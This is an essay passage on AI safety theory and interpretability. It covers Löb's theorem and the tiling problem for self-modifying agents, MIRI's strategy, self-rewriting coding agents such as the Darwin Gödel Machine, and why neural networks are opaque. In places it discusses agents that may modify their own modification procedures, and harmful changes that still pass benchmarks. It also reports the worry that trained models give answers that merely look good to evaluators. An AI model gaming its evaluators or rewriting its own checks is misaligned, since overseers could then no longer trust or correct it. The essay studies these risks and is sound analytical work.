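Löb's theorem, a result in logic, blocks the last step, which looks trivial because A already relies on T for its own decisions. For any statement S, if T proves "if T proves S, then S", then T also proves S. So A can complete the last step for an action only if T already proves that the action is safe, which means A would have to do B's reasoning in advance. For an unsafe action, the step is impossible unless T proves falsehoods, even though B would never take that action.

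The theorem follows from another of Gödel's results, that no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves "if T proves S, then S" but does not prove S. Let T* be T with "S is false" added as an axiom. T* is consistent, because the new axiom could only produce a contradiction if T proved S. From "S is false" and "if T proves S, then S", T* proves that T does not prove S. But "T does not prove S" is equivalent to "T* is consistent", so T* proves its own consistency. This contradicts Gödel's result, so T must prove S.

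An agent can still trust a weaker theory than its own. PA is the standard set of axioms for arithmetic with whole numbers. PA1 is PA plus, for every statement S, the axiom "if PA proves S, then S". PA2 extends PA1 with the same axioms about PA1, and so on. An agent that uses PA2 can approve a successor that uses PA1, and that successor can approve one that uses PA. The chain stops there, because an agent that uses PA cannot approve another that uses PA. An agent that started with PA100 could hand over to a successor a hundred times, but each successor could prove less than the one before, which is undesirable in an AI that is supposed to improve itself.

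In the paper's abstract, reproduced in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff claim technical methods for avoiding the obstacle, but only a partial answer to the puzzles behind it. They also extended their model to partly unknown but deterministic environments, and very crudely to probabilities.

Two larger problems remained. Real agents have to act on probabilities, which can change as they learn more. An action that looks 99% likely to be safe today may look 40% likely tomorrow. The parent's approval of the successor relied on theorems, which stay proved whatever the agent learns later. Real agents also have limited computing time, so they cannot search for the best possible successor. Yudkowsky thought that accepting any successor that was good enough was too weak a standard, and that Schmidhuber's rule, which compares the new program with the old one,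 was underspecified.

Work on the probabilistic version has continued. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, which removes the obstacle. Researchers still have to prove that an agent that reasons probabilistically will keep its properties.

Their first theorem concerns an agent that chooses a complete policy, a rule covering every situation it might face, in a single expected-utility calculation. For every policy that involves self-modification, there is another that produces the same outward behaviour without it. If rewards depend only on outward behaviour, the two policies are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

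Demski and colleagues call this result "not very satisfying". The original problem was how an agent could trust a later self whose choices it cannot predict, and an agent that settles everything in one calculation never has to do that. Another of their theorems lets the agent decide each case separately but assumes that its decisions will not work against one another, an assumption they call "bold and unjustifiable". They say that theorems of this kind need a lot more work before anyone can draw much practical advice from them.

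### What a proof would leave out

Even a complete solution to the tiling problem would have covered only part of what people want from a safe AI. Muehlhauser explained the gap with examples from cryptography. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that anyone who could efficiently break his encryption system could also efficiently factor large numbers, which means finding the smaller numbers that multiply to make them. People called such systems "provably secure", although nobody had proved that factoring is hard.

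Ron Rivest soon pointed out that an attacker who tricked the user into decrypting a message of the attacker's choosing could break Rabin's system much more easily. The proof was correct, but it did not cover such an attacker. Other attackers have measured how much electricity a computer uses while it encrypts, which security proofs usually ignore. Sometimes the proof itself is wrong. In 2007 researchers published a digital signature scheme with a four-page security proof, and in 2009 another group showed that the scheme was easy to break.

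A proof of Friendliness could fail in the same ways. The formal definition might leave out something people care about, or the proof might contain an error. Muehlhauser thought Friendliness would be much harder to define than security, because defining it involves a good deal of philosophy, which humans are notoriously bad at. For these reasons, MIRI's staff tried to avoid the phrase "provably Friendly".

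He nevertheless said MIRI's message was that a Friendly AI might work with a proof and definitely would not work without one. The second claim is stronger than the arguments for it support. Small independent risks do add up over repeated changes, but there could be ways to prevent this without a proof, such as allowing the AI far fewer changes.

MIRI did not expect to verify an entire AI either. Muehlhauser mentions that early general AIs might be built in layers, with only the "top" control layer designed so that people could prove things about it. In a robot, for instance, a small set of written rules might decide when to move and when to stop, while less transparent software recognised objects and controlled the motors. People could then prove that the robot never starts to move when its software reports a person in the way, but not that the software notices every person. The proposal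 allows neural networks in the lower layers, but part of the safety case would then depend on them.

### One model among ten billion

As soon as the tiling paper appeared, a commenter below the post questioned whether a self-improving AI would reason by formal proof at all, asking why anyone should expect this model to be relevant. The commenter said one could also model such an AI on the Chinese economy, which is in some sense a powerful self-improving process, or on a chess program that adjusts its strategy according to which moves tend to win. They would have bet heavily that a paper on keeping either of those stable was not a cost-effective way to reduce the risk from AI.

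The commenter argued that to make a good case for the research, MIRI would have to show that its model was not just one of perhaps 10^10 about equally likely to be realised. The commenter suggested that it might be better to wait until people could see what general AI would look like and then work out how to make that kind safe.

Yudkowsky answered that this was how to start on a difficult basic question. The paper had many disclaimers about where its methods would fail, and he counted them as progress, because someone who can state exactly why a method fails for probabilistic agents understands the problem better than someone "staring dumbly" at it. He would also have welcomed a paper on how one economy could build another while preserving what it ultimately valued, which he saw as a different angle on the same question.

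In the post itself, he used chess as the comparison. A description of how to play perfect chess with unlimited computing power is far from a working program like Deep Blue. But someone who cannot give even that description is confused about chess and cannot build a program that plays well on a real computer. He allowed that the same might not hold for self-modifying AI. He also refused to defend the work by arguing that the high stakes justified pursuing even a tiny chance of success, so he needed the model to have a reasonable chance of being relevant.

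The commenter has so far been closer to right about which model would matter. The systems that came closest to general intelligence do not decide what to do by searching for proofs in a fixed theory, so they do not face the Löbian obstacle in the form Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described. But the commenter's advice to wait would work only if there was enough time to make the new kind of AI safe once people could see what it was. Risks also accumulate in any system that changes itself many times, whether or not it uses logic.

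### After neural networks took over

By 2018 the success of neural networks had led MIRI to change its plans, but not to work on neural networks itself. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) argued that even great progress in making current systems more robust would not be enough, since a general AI built on similar principles would be "too opaque to align in practice". One group of its researchers wanted to replace gradient descent with new methods designed from the start to be transparent. These methods would have to be as widely applicable as gradient descent, but not necessarily as fast or easy to use. MIRI warned that these methods would not be classifying images any time soon.

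This work used software experiments as well as mathematics, and MIRI kept most of the details private. Soares reported that he had stumbled on a solution to the original version of the tiling problem while doing it. He wrote that a paper would be out soon, or "at least, eventually." None of the researchers expected the new line of work to end soon.

Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the attempt to find foundations that did not rely on gradient descent had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky was still hopeful enough to make it their main effort. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory was wrong. They stopped partly because they were moving too slowly, given how soon general AI might arrive. The project's end is therefore weak evidence that transparent foundations are impossible,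 but it suggests they are hard to find in a few years. MIRI was no more hopeful about most of the alternatives other researchers had proposed.

Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, wrote in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024) that MIRI thought the whole field of AI alignment was very unlikely to progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction.

Meanwhile, other researchers returned to Schmidhuber's idea without the proofs. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a system of coding agents that rewrite their own code. Each agent is a program, written in ordinary readable code, that uses a language model to work on programming tasks. The program provides the model with tools and instructions, while the model's weights stay fixed. The system keeps an archive of agents and repeats the following steps:

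1. It selects a parent agent from the archive.
2. The parent modifies a copy of its own code, which produces a new agent.
3. The system tests the new agent on a set of programming problems.
4. It adds the new agent to the archive if the agent works well enough, and otherwise discards it.

The archive lets the system explore several lines of development at once instead of always building on the current best agent. During the experiment, the best score on SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from open-source software, rose from 20% to 50%. The best score on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

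A Gödel machine could hardly have made these changes. To prove that a new tool is useful, it would need axioms from which it could derive how the language model will respond to the tool, and nobody can write those down. The new system tries the tool and checks the score. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes this as relaxing the requirement of proof to "empirical validation", and adds that nobody had a feasible implementation of Schmidhuber's machine until powerful language-model agents arrived.

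It is also almost exactly the kind of testing that Yudkowsky rejected in 2013, a process modelled on evolution that scores programs on a set of test problems. The results show that a system can improve itself considerably this way, which he had not denied. He objected that average scores cannot rule out a rare and disastrous change. A benchmark of programming problems measures how well an agent programs, so a change that left this skill intact but damaged something else could pass.

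In the 2025 system, the agents could not change the procedure that chose parents and maintained the archive. Some other systems have loosened this restriction. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* names two, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, whose procedure for making modifications can itself be modified. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes as an approximation to Schmidhuber's ideal, guides its search with a measure based on all of an agent's descendants. Like Schmidhuber's proposal, this measure takes some account of later rewrites, but it is estimated from test results.

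## How can a network be opaque when every number in it can be read?

In 2024 Meta published the weights of the language model Llama 3.1 405B. Anyone who accepts the licence can download all 405 billion of them, look at any one and change it. But if the model gives a strange answer, neither Meta nor the person who downloaded it can find out why just by reading the file. People call such a model opaque, but they also use the word for a lender's secret scoring rules, which a customer could easily follow if the lender showed them.

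A system can be opaque because it is *inaccessible*, meaning that people are unable or not allowed to look at its parts. It can also be opaque because it is *unintelligible*, meaning that the parts would make no sense to people even if they could look at every one. A system can have either problem, both or neither.

| | People can follow how it works | People cannot follow how it works |
|---|---|---|
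| **Anyone can look inside** | Karpathy's 200-line program microgpt. It needs only an afternoon's reading. | The published weights of Llama 3.1 405B. They need research. |
| **Outsiders cannot look inside** | The formula for FICO credit scores. It needs disclosure. | GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023 without its weights. It needs disclosure and then research. |

FICO is the company behind a credit score that many American lenders use. According to Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, it trains its credit models with logistic regression and gives interpretability as a reason for that choice. Logistic regression works like the linear model that predicted salaries, with an extra step that converts the total into a probability. The facts it uses about a borrower include the number of late payments and the debt ratio. FICO keeps the exact formula to itself, but a made-up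 one of the same general kind shows how easy it would be to use:

z = 3 - 0.5 × (late payments) - 2 × (debt ratio)

chance of repaying = 1 / (1 + e^(-z))

For a borrower with two late payments and a debt ratio of 0.5, z is 1 and the chance of repaying is 73%. Without the late payments, z would be 2 and the chance 88%. A borrower who saw this formula could work out exactly how much the late payments had lowered the estimate.

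A system can be inaccessible to some people and not to others. FICO's analysts can already see its credit-scoring formula, and disclosure would put everyone else in their position. Some of OpenAI's engineers can see GPT-4's weights, but they understand the model no better than someone who has downloaded Llama understands Llama. If OpenAI published the weights, outsiders could read them but still couldn't follow how GPT-4 works.

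### What an auditor gains from access

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a lender penalises people from a particular town. If the lender uses a simple formula, the auditor can check whether the town, or something closely linked to it, appears there. If the lender uses a large neural network, none of its weights is labelled with the town's name. The auditor can still run the network on thousands of pairs of applications that differ only in the address and compare the results. These tests give good evidence about those applications, but the auditor could have done most of them without seeing the weights.

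Lipton gives an example in which reading a model would reveal something that ordinary testing would miss. Researchers trained a model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and it predicted a lower risk for those who also had asthma. This was accurate, because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively and fewer of them died. But if a hospital used the model to decide who needed urgent treatment, patients with asthma would lose the care that had kept them alive. Checking the predictions against past records would not expose the problem, but a doctor who could read that asthma lowered the predicted risk might well see it.

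Disclosure can also have a downside. Lipton notes that borrowers can improve their debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits while spending the same amount. This raises their credit score without making them any more likely to repay, and if enough people do it, the score may stop predicting much. Publishing the exact formula would presumably make such tricks easier.

### Competing definitions of opacity

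Jenna Burrell, who studies the social effects of technology, described three forms of opacity in *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016). Companies and governments keep algorithms secret, most people cannot read code, and machine learning adjusts many numbers at once in a way that does not match how people reason. Secrecy can make an algorithm inaccessible, and the mismatch with human reasoning can make it unintelligible. The inability to read code is a problem only for some people. A course would help someone who has never learned Python to understand microgpt, but no course teaches people to read Llama's weights.

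In 2009 the philosopher Paul Humphreys, writing about computer simulations, used a broader definition. He called a process "epistemically opaque" to a person at a given time if the person does not then know everything about the process that is relevant to knowledge. The definition applies whatever the reason for not knowing, so FICO's formula is opaque to its customers and Llama is opaque to everyone. A single missing piece of relevant knowledge makes a process opaque, so most large programs are probably opaque to everyone who uses them.

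In earlier work, Humphreys described some simulations as too fast for people to follow, and suggested that slowing one down until a person could examine each step would make it transparent. The philosopher Creel objects in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* that large programs are hard to follow because they have too many steps to check, not because they run too fast. Even a simple sum runs too fast for anyone to watch, but people can check it afterwards. Looking at each of Llama's weights once, at one weight per second, would take nearly 13,000 years. Creel adds that even a person with enough time might not understand how all the steps work together, or how much each one contributed to the result.

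Lipton, a computer scientist, ignores secrecy and looks at the model itself. He separates three properties that people call transparency:

- *Simulatability*: a person can work through the whole calculation, from input to prediction, in a reasonable time.
- *Decomposability*: every input, weight and step has an intuitive meaning.
- *Algorithmic transparency*: people understand the training method well enough to prove things about it, such as that it will always settle on one solution.

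FICO's formula could have all three and still be secret, while Llama has none of them. The two-unit network for the absolute value is easy to simulate and decompose, so a model is not opaque just because it is a neural network. Lipton points out that a deep enough decision tree, or a linear model with enough inputs, could be less transparent than a compact network.

Decision trees also show that one decision can be easier to follow than a whole model. A tree with 20 levels of yes-or-no questions has more than a million endings, but each decision takes only 20 questions. Creel argues that being able to follow one path is not enough to make the whole system transparent. If it were, a vast program would count as transparent because someone could trace the short path to an error message.

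A weight with an obvious meaning can still mislead. In Lipton's example, a linear model may link vaccination to a higher or lower risk of flu, depending on whether the model includes old age, infancy and weak immune systems. Vulnerable people may be more likely both to get vaccinated and to catch flu, so the vaccine can appear harmful if the model leaves out their vulnerability.

Lipton notes that humans have none of the three properties. The reasons people give for their decisions are *post-hoc explanations*, which can be informative without describing what happened in the brain. People still trust one another, so unintelligibility alone cannot be a reason to distrust something completely.

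### One answer at three levels

Creel writes about opacity that affects even skilled people with full access to a computer system. She distinguishes three kinds of knowledge about such a system, and a person can have any one of them without the others. Suppose, for example, that an engineer runs Llama on her own computers, types "Name a fruit", and gets the answer "apple".

*Run transparency* is knowledge of what happened in a particular run, including the hardware and the data. The engineer can have nearly all of it. She can record the exact input text, the weights, every activation and every random choice. The random choices matter because a language model outputs a list of probabilities for the next piece of text, and the program that runs it often picks one by chance. If "apple" had a probability of 60% and "banana" 25%, another draw could easily have produced "banana". The record might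 also reveal a forgotten instruction to promote apples, or a hardware fault. Creel's example of a hardware fault is cosmic rays corrupting the data from telescopes carried on balloons, which nobody could discover by reading the telescope's code.

*Structural transparency* means knowing how the code carries out an algorithm. The engineer can have this for the inference program, since she can find the lines that multiply the weights and the line that picks the next piece of text. She can also trace the calculation through any unit. But the network has a huge number of small, similar units, and Creel thinks a map of such parts is not enough to explain the result.

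*Functional transparency* is knowledge of the rule by which the system turns inputs into outputs. The engineer knows that the network was trained by gradient descent, but not what rule the training produced. Perhaps the network favours the fruit that people mention most often, or words near the start of the alphabet. Either rule would give "apple", but if she asks for a vegetable, the alphabetical rule would give something like "artichoke" and the other something more common, such as "carrot". Experiments like this can separate the rules she has thought of, but the network may follow one that nobody has thought of, or a mixture of many.

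Some tools provide part of the missing knowledge. Creel discusses LIME, which explains a single decision by building a simple linear model that imitates the original system on very similar inputs. If the system diagnoses flu, LIME might list sneezing, a headache and the absence of fatigue. A doctor can use that list to judge the diagnosis, but the list does not show how the original system reached it, because that system never produced such a list.

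Google researchers generated pictures that a network would classify as dumbbells. The dumbbells in the pictures had arms attached, and the researchers suspected that the network had never been shown a dumbbell without someone lifting it. They found this mistake without understanding the whole network, but Creel says it is hard to tell which units to alter to correct such a mistake, so researchers typically retrain the network with better examples.

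### The "white box" argument

In *AI is easy to control* (2023), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. They argue in part that neural networks are "white boxes", which people can see into and alter, while human brains are "black boxes". Parents and teachers have to influence a child from outside, by example, reward and punishment. This works fairly well, though children sometimes do the opposite of what adults tell them. If people could observe and modify everything in a brain, they could calculate which changes to its connections would produce the behaviour they wanted.

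Developers can use gradient descent to correct a network without understanding it first. When gradient descent corrected the faulty weight in the absolute-value network, it used only the weights, the input and the error, so nobody needed to know what the unit was for. Belrose and Pope add that developers control everything the network takes in, and can reset its memory and repeat an experiment as often as they like.

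In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, the AI safety researcher Byrnes (2023) replied that two facts should be common ground. The first is that developers can view any weight or activation in a language model, whereas nobody can measure all the neurons of even a mouse in real time. The second is that a satisfying explanation of why the model's output was "apple" and not "banana" might take decades of work. By contrast, aircraft designers can probably explain fairly quickly why an aircraft behaves oddly in unusually low air pressure, and the programmers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, can often explain its behaviour in minutes. Byrnes thought that neither fact was enough on its own to make anyone optimistic or pessimistic, and he wanted people to stop using the terms "white box" and "black box".

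In a comment on Byrnes's post, Kaj Sotala doubted that an explanation would take decades. He guessed that researchers would have a fairly rigorous way to answer such questions in less than ten years, unless developers kept switching to networks that worked on entirely different principles. Even if he is right, developers will have to wait for explanations of networks they can already access.

Belrose also replied there, saying that her argument did not depend on explanations. It required only what she called white-box optimization, meaning methods such as gradient descent that change the network directly. Developers can also stop an AI partway through its reasoning or return it to an earlier state.

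Byrnes objected that a future AI might learn continuously, as people do. Its weights would then change whenever it did anything, so earlier experiments might no longer apply. Belrose answered that developers could let the AI learn during the experiments and see what happened. That test is sensible, but the AI would keep learning after release, from situations the developers had not tried.

How much can optimization achieve without understanding? Section 1's second formula for the absolute value suggests a limit:

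|x| = 2·ReLU(x) - ReLU(x + 10) + 10

This network is correct for every x between -10 and 10. For x = -20, both ReLU units give 0 and the output is 10, when it should be 20. If every training example lies between -10 and 10, the loss is zero and gradient descent doesn't change the weights. Tests within that range would also miss the mistake. Developers would have to think of testing an input such as -20 to find it, unless they understood why the network contains the number 10 and could predict the mistake without running the network.

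Optimization also depends on the target people set. Sam Marks, another commenter, agreed that white-box access and better control over training were advantages. But he worried about training AI systems to produce answers that look good to human evaluators, which may not be the answers the evaluators want. Precise control over the weights would not correct this, because the training would be working as intended.

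Belrose and Pope have a strong case about control, because researchers can do things to a network that nobody can do to a person. They can copy it, measure every part of it, edit it and run the same conversation a thousand times from the same starting point. Byrnes is right that they can do all this and still not know why the system acts as it does. They can change its behaviour on the cases they test without knowing what it will do on the others.

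Some people still prefer to call networks black boxes. *Most People Don't Realize We Have No Idea How Our AIs Work* defends the term by comparing a network to a homomorphically encrypted computation, in which a computer works on encrypted data without decrypting it. Someone without the key can watch every operation and learn almost nothing about what it is for. The comparison is useful but somewhat too strong, because encryption is meant to reveal nothing to people without the key, while researchers have explained parts of some networks. But an encrypted computation has a key, and nobody has anything like one for a large network.

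### Programs that nobody can follow

Ordinary software can be unintelligible too, even when anyone may read the source code. This line computes the absolute value of almost any 32-bit whole number in the programming language C, on most computers:

```
(x ^ (x >> 31)) - (x >> 31)
```

The expression x >> 31 is 0 if x is positive or zero and -1 if x is negative. The symbol ^ compares two numbers digit by digit in binary. Comparing x with 0 leaves x unchanged, while comparing -3 with -1 gives 2. Subtracting -1 from 2 then gives 3. Programmers have used such tricks to make code faster. People who write malicious software sometimes go much further, deliberately obscuring their code with meaningless names and steps that do nothing.

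More often, programs become hard to follow because they grow. Creel describes climate models that scientists have assembled over many years from separate models of the air, oceans, ice and vegetation. To make the parts work together, programmers add *kludges*, local fixes with no basis in the theory behind the model. The code remains available, but it may no longer match any algorithm a scientist could describe.

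Plain mistakes can also go unnoticed in large programs. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a cosmology project, ran the same calculation in two standard software packages, CLASS and CAMB. Comparing the results exposed coding errors that cosmologists had not known about. Creel also mentions genetic programming, in which a computer repeatedly mutates and recombines programs and keeps the ones that perform best. The resulting program is made of instructions but may be so long and strange that nobody understands it.

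So written code does not guarantee the understanding that the early Friendly AI theorists wanted, but it usually gives people a better start. Programmers chose the parts of a climate model for reasons, which some of them may remember or have written down, and deliberately obscured code often began as a clear version. A trained network has no such history. The Linux kernel, Byrnes's example, is enormous, yet the people who work on it can still explain most of what it does.

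### Christiano's "inaccessible information"

The AI researcher Paul Christiano used a similar term for something else in his essay *Inaccessible information* (2020). He meant knowledge that a model may have but that people cannot easily get out of it because they cannot check the answers. The term does not refer to whether anyone is allowed to look at the weights.

Suppose developers train a model to predict what Alice will say next, and check each prediction against what she says. To predict her well, the model may have come to represent what she is thinking, and the developers might want to ask it about her thoughts. But they can't see those thoughts themselves, so they can't tell a true answer from a merely plausible one, and they can't simply train the model to give true answers. In Christiano's terms, Alice's words are accessible information, but her thoughts are inaccessible even if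 the developers can read every weight in the model.

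## Why does training produce networks that people cannot read?

According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." The loss that gradient descent reduces usually has no term for how easily a person could follow the network's calculation. For example, both earlier networks for the absolute value have zero loss between -10 and 10, although the one containing the number 10 is much harder to read.

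Programmers make their code readable because somebody has to maintain it. They name the variables, divide the program into modules and write comments so that they or their colleagues can fix it later. The program would run just as well if someone replaced every name in it with random letters. Nobody maintains a neural network by editing its weights one at a time, so developers can keep improving a network they cannot read.

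Dean Pomerleau saw the consequences in 1991, when he was a graduate student teaching a neural network to steer a military Humvee. According to Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* (2016), the network learned from watching him drive and seemed to work until the Humvee approached a bridge and swerved, forcing him to grab the wheel. After testing the network on many images, he found that it had been using the grass beside the road to judge the road's direction. This rule had given the right answers during training, so the loss did not penalize it.

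### Too many numbers

At one weight per second, a person would need about 31,700 years to look at a trillion weights. A thousand people could share the work and finish in about 32 years, but they still wouldn't understand the network, because a weight, unlike an encyclopedia article, means little by itself. Its effect depends on the two units it connects, and what those units do depends on many other weights.

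Networks would be easier to read if each unit had one recognisable function. Some units do, especially in networks that classify images, where researchers have found units that respond to curves at a particular angle. Such units seem to be rare in language models. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook account of deep learning, gives the example of a unit that responds to city names, date formats, pieces of computer code and proper names, depending on the context. Researchers call a unit with several meanings *polysemantic*. Someone who sees that it is active still doesn't know which meaning applies.

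### Three features in two numbers

One explanation for these units is *superposition*, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, or activations to store them in. A feature is a property the network represents, such as "this text is in French". Researchers often find that a feature corresponds to a direction, which is a fixed pattern across several activations, rather than to a single unit.

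Suppose a network has only two activations in which to record whether a text is in French, is about chess, or contains a recipe. Two activations can be drawn as a point on a plane, and the network can give each feature a direction 120 degrees from the other two:

- French: (1, 0)
- Chess: (-0.5, 0.866)
- Recipe: (-0.5, -0.866)

If a text has more than one feature, the network adds their directions together. To read a feature back, the next layer takes the dot product of the activations with that feature's direction, which means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. Each of these directions has a dot product of 1 with itself and -0.5 with each of the others. For a French text with neither of the other features, the three dot products are 1, -0.5 and -0.5. ReLU turns the negative numbers into 0, which correctly leaves only the French feature.

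| Features in the text | Activations | French | Chess | Recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| French and chess | (0.5, 0.866) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the text has two of the three features, the network recovers the correct pair at half strength, but if it has all three, they cancel out and the result is the same as for a text with none.

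These errors matter little if the features rarely occur together. If each appears independently in 1% of texts, about 99% of the texts with any of the three features have only one, and the network recovers that feature without error. The squared error, summed over the three features, averages about 0.00015 per text. The network could instead give French and chess an axis each and ignore recipes, but the average error would then be 0.01, more than sixty times as large. If each feature appeared in half of all texts, superposition would do worse, with an average error of 0.56 against 0.5 for ignoring recipes. So when features are rare, training a network to reduce its loss will tend to produce superposition.

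The drawback is that neither activation corresponds to a single topic. French raises the first activation, while chess and recipes both lower it. Chess raises the second, and recipes lower it. Rotating the axes would not fix this, because two perpendicular axes cannot line up with three directions.

Larger networks have much more room for this. A space with n dimensions has at most n directions that are exactly perpendicular, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. Many features of language are also very rare. Any given minor public figure appears in few sentences, so a network can store many such people in the same units with little interference.

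### How far the explanation has held up

The standard account of superposition comes from *Toy Models of Superposition*, by researchers at Harvard and the AI company Anthropic. In one experiment, a small network had only two dimensions in which to store five features of differing importance. When all the features were usually present, it stored the two most important on separate axes and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. A similar network without the final ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions.

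The researchers claimed to have clearly demonstrated that this happens, not to have invented the idea, which *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) traces to earlier work on the lists of numbers that networks use to represent words. They warned that it was "very unclear" how much would carry over to real networks.

In one well-studied image classifier, mixed units become more common in the later layers, as superposition would predict if those layers represent rarer things, such as a floppy ear rather than an edge. But Barez and colleagues still list superposition among their field's hypotheses. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites a 2024 result that mixed units can arise not only from a shortage of dimensions but also by accident, from noise or from some of the penalties that developers add to the loss.

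Researchers may also have overcounted the units that have more than one meaning. A unit that responds to "bank" in sentences about both money and rivers seems to have two meanings, but it may only detect the word. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) compares the overlap between two senses of one word with the overlap between different words that share a meaning. It finds that most units that respond to both senses track the word itself, and only a small remainder looks like superposition. This is a good reason to distrust some standard measurements, but it does less to explain a unit that responds to both city names and date formats, which have no spelling in common.

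### Training a network to be readable

If the loss ignores legibility, developers could try adding a term that rewards it. *Toy Models of Superposition* reports that penalising activations removed superposition from small networks but made them worse at their task. The paper predicts that a large language model would lose a lot of performance, because superposition in effect makes the model bigger. It also suggests that a network that used computation only on its active units might have room for a separate unit for each feature, since computing power limits developers more than the number of units does.

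OpenAI made the best-known attempt to train readable networks, by restricting the weights. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on Python code. Most of the models had eight layers and were 2,048 activations wide. After each training step, the researchers set all but the largest weights to zero, and their sparsest models kept only about one in a thousand. With so few connections, a network cannot spread a concept across many units as easily.

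To measure the effect, the team wrote 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a piece of quoted text should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest *circuit*, or set of connected parts, that could still do the task when they froze every other part of the network at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks with the same loss.

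The circuit for quotation marks is simple enough to describe in words. One unit detects an opening quotation mark, single or double, and another's output is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head, a component that carries information from earlier in the text to a later position, then finds the opening mark and copies its type to where the closing mark belongs.

Another circuit counts how deeply one list is nested inside another by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the text so far. The team predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. It did, and ordinary networks of similar ability made the same mistake. Predicting the failure before seeing it is strong evidence that the team had understood the circuit.

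Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues write that such models are "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities", and they had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A researcher needed about a day to explain a single circuit, even though the team had picked three that looked simple. In harder tasks, some parts still had several meanings, and OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) acknowledges that large parts of the models' computation remain unexplained.

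When leogao (2025) announced *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* on the AI Alignment Forum, Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale. He presumed that the circuitry for an AI's high-level goals and principles would involve many more than two units and two attention channels. The early Friendly AI theorists had most wanted to read those goals.

It is also uncertain how much even the small circuits explain, because a circuit cut out of a network can perform a task differently from the whole network. Jacob Drori reproduced the main results in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, but found evidence that the circuits do not match the model's "true computations".

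In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied individual weights without choosing tasks. They set one weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, had a language model write a short rule for when that weight mattered, and tested the rule on new text. The rules passed for about 15% of the nonzero weights they sampled in OpenAI's sparse model and about 10% in one that Drori had trained, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary networks. Sparse training clearly helps, but most of the nonzero weights still had no reliable rule, and a rule for when a weight matters does not explain what the weight contributes.

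Other methods have looser requirements and smaller drawbacks. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) reject the assumption that making a model interpretable makes it less capable. Their company, Guide Labs, trained Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters and an extra layer of named concepts just before the output. They built a library of more than 33,000 concepts and labelled the training text with them. If the model answered "apple", a user could see how much each concept had added to the score for that word, and could strengthen or weaken a concept.

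By the company's own figures, Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark results of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. In smaller experiments, the penalty for adding the concepts did not grow with scale. But the concept layer accounts for only 4% of the parameters, and an ordinary transformer does most of the computation before it. A user can learn which concepts led to "apple" but not how the model arrived at them. Some information also reaches the output without passing through any named concept. That probably helps performance, since *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models often lose accuracy when everything has to pass through a fixed list of concepts.

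How hard it is to make a network legible depends heavily on what people want to read. Readable labels near the output seem fairly easy to get, while an account of the whole calculation has so far been extremely hard to produce and is still incomplete.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that many important decisions don't require an opaque model. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she objects to training such a model and then building a second method to explain it. She thinks this perpetuates bad practice in areas such as medicine and criminal justice, where people should use models they can understand directly. In *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), she and a co-author add that it is unclear whether a high-stakes decision ever requires a black box. They treat low-stakes tasks,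 such as recognising handwriting or classifying images on the internet, differently.

Her case is strongest for tables, where each column already has a name. A *generalized additive model* gives every column its own curve and adds up the results:

prediction = f₁(age) + f₂(blood pressure) + f₃(asthma) + ...

A doctor can look at each part of such a model separately and might well notice the misleading effect of asthma in Lipton's example. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) reports that these models remain competitive with neural networks on tables, especially small tables. They do worse when the effect of one column depends on several others. Even then, a deep network is often not the best choice, because large collections of decision trees generally beat it on tables, though they are harder to read than a single tree.

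A model of a readable type can still be hard to read. Some additive models include surfaces that show how two inputs act together, but Koike (2026) points out in *BAM* that these surfaces are often too irregular for anyone to check against what they know. Koike restricted each surface to a simple bump. On six datasets, the resulting models were about as accurate as standard additive models and nearly as accurate as the more complicated ones.

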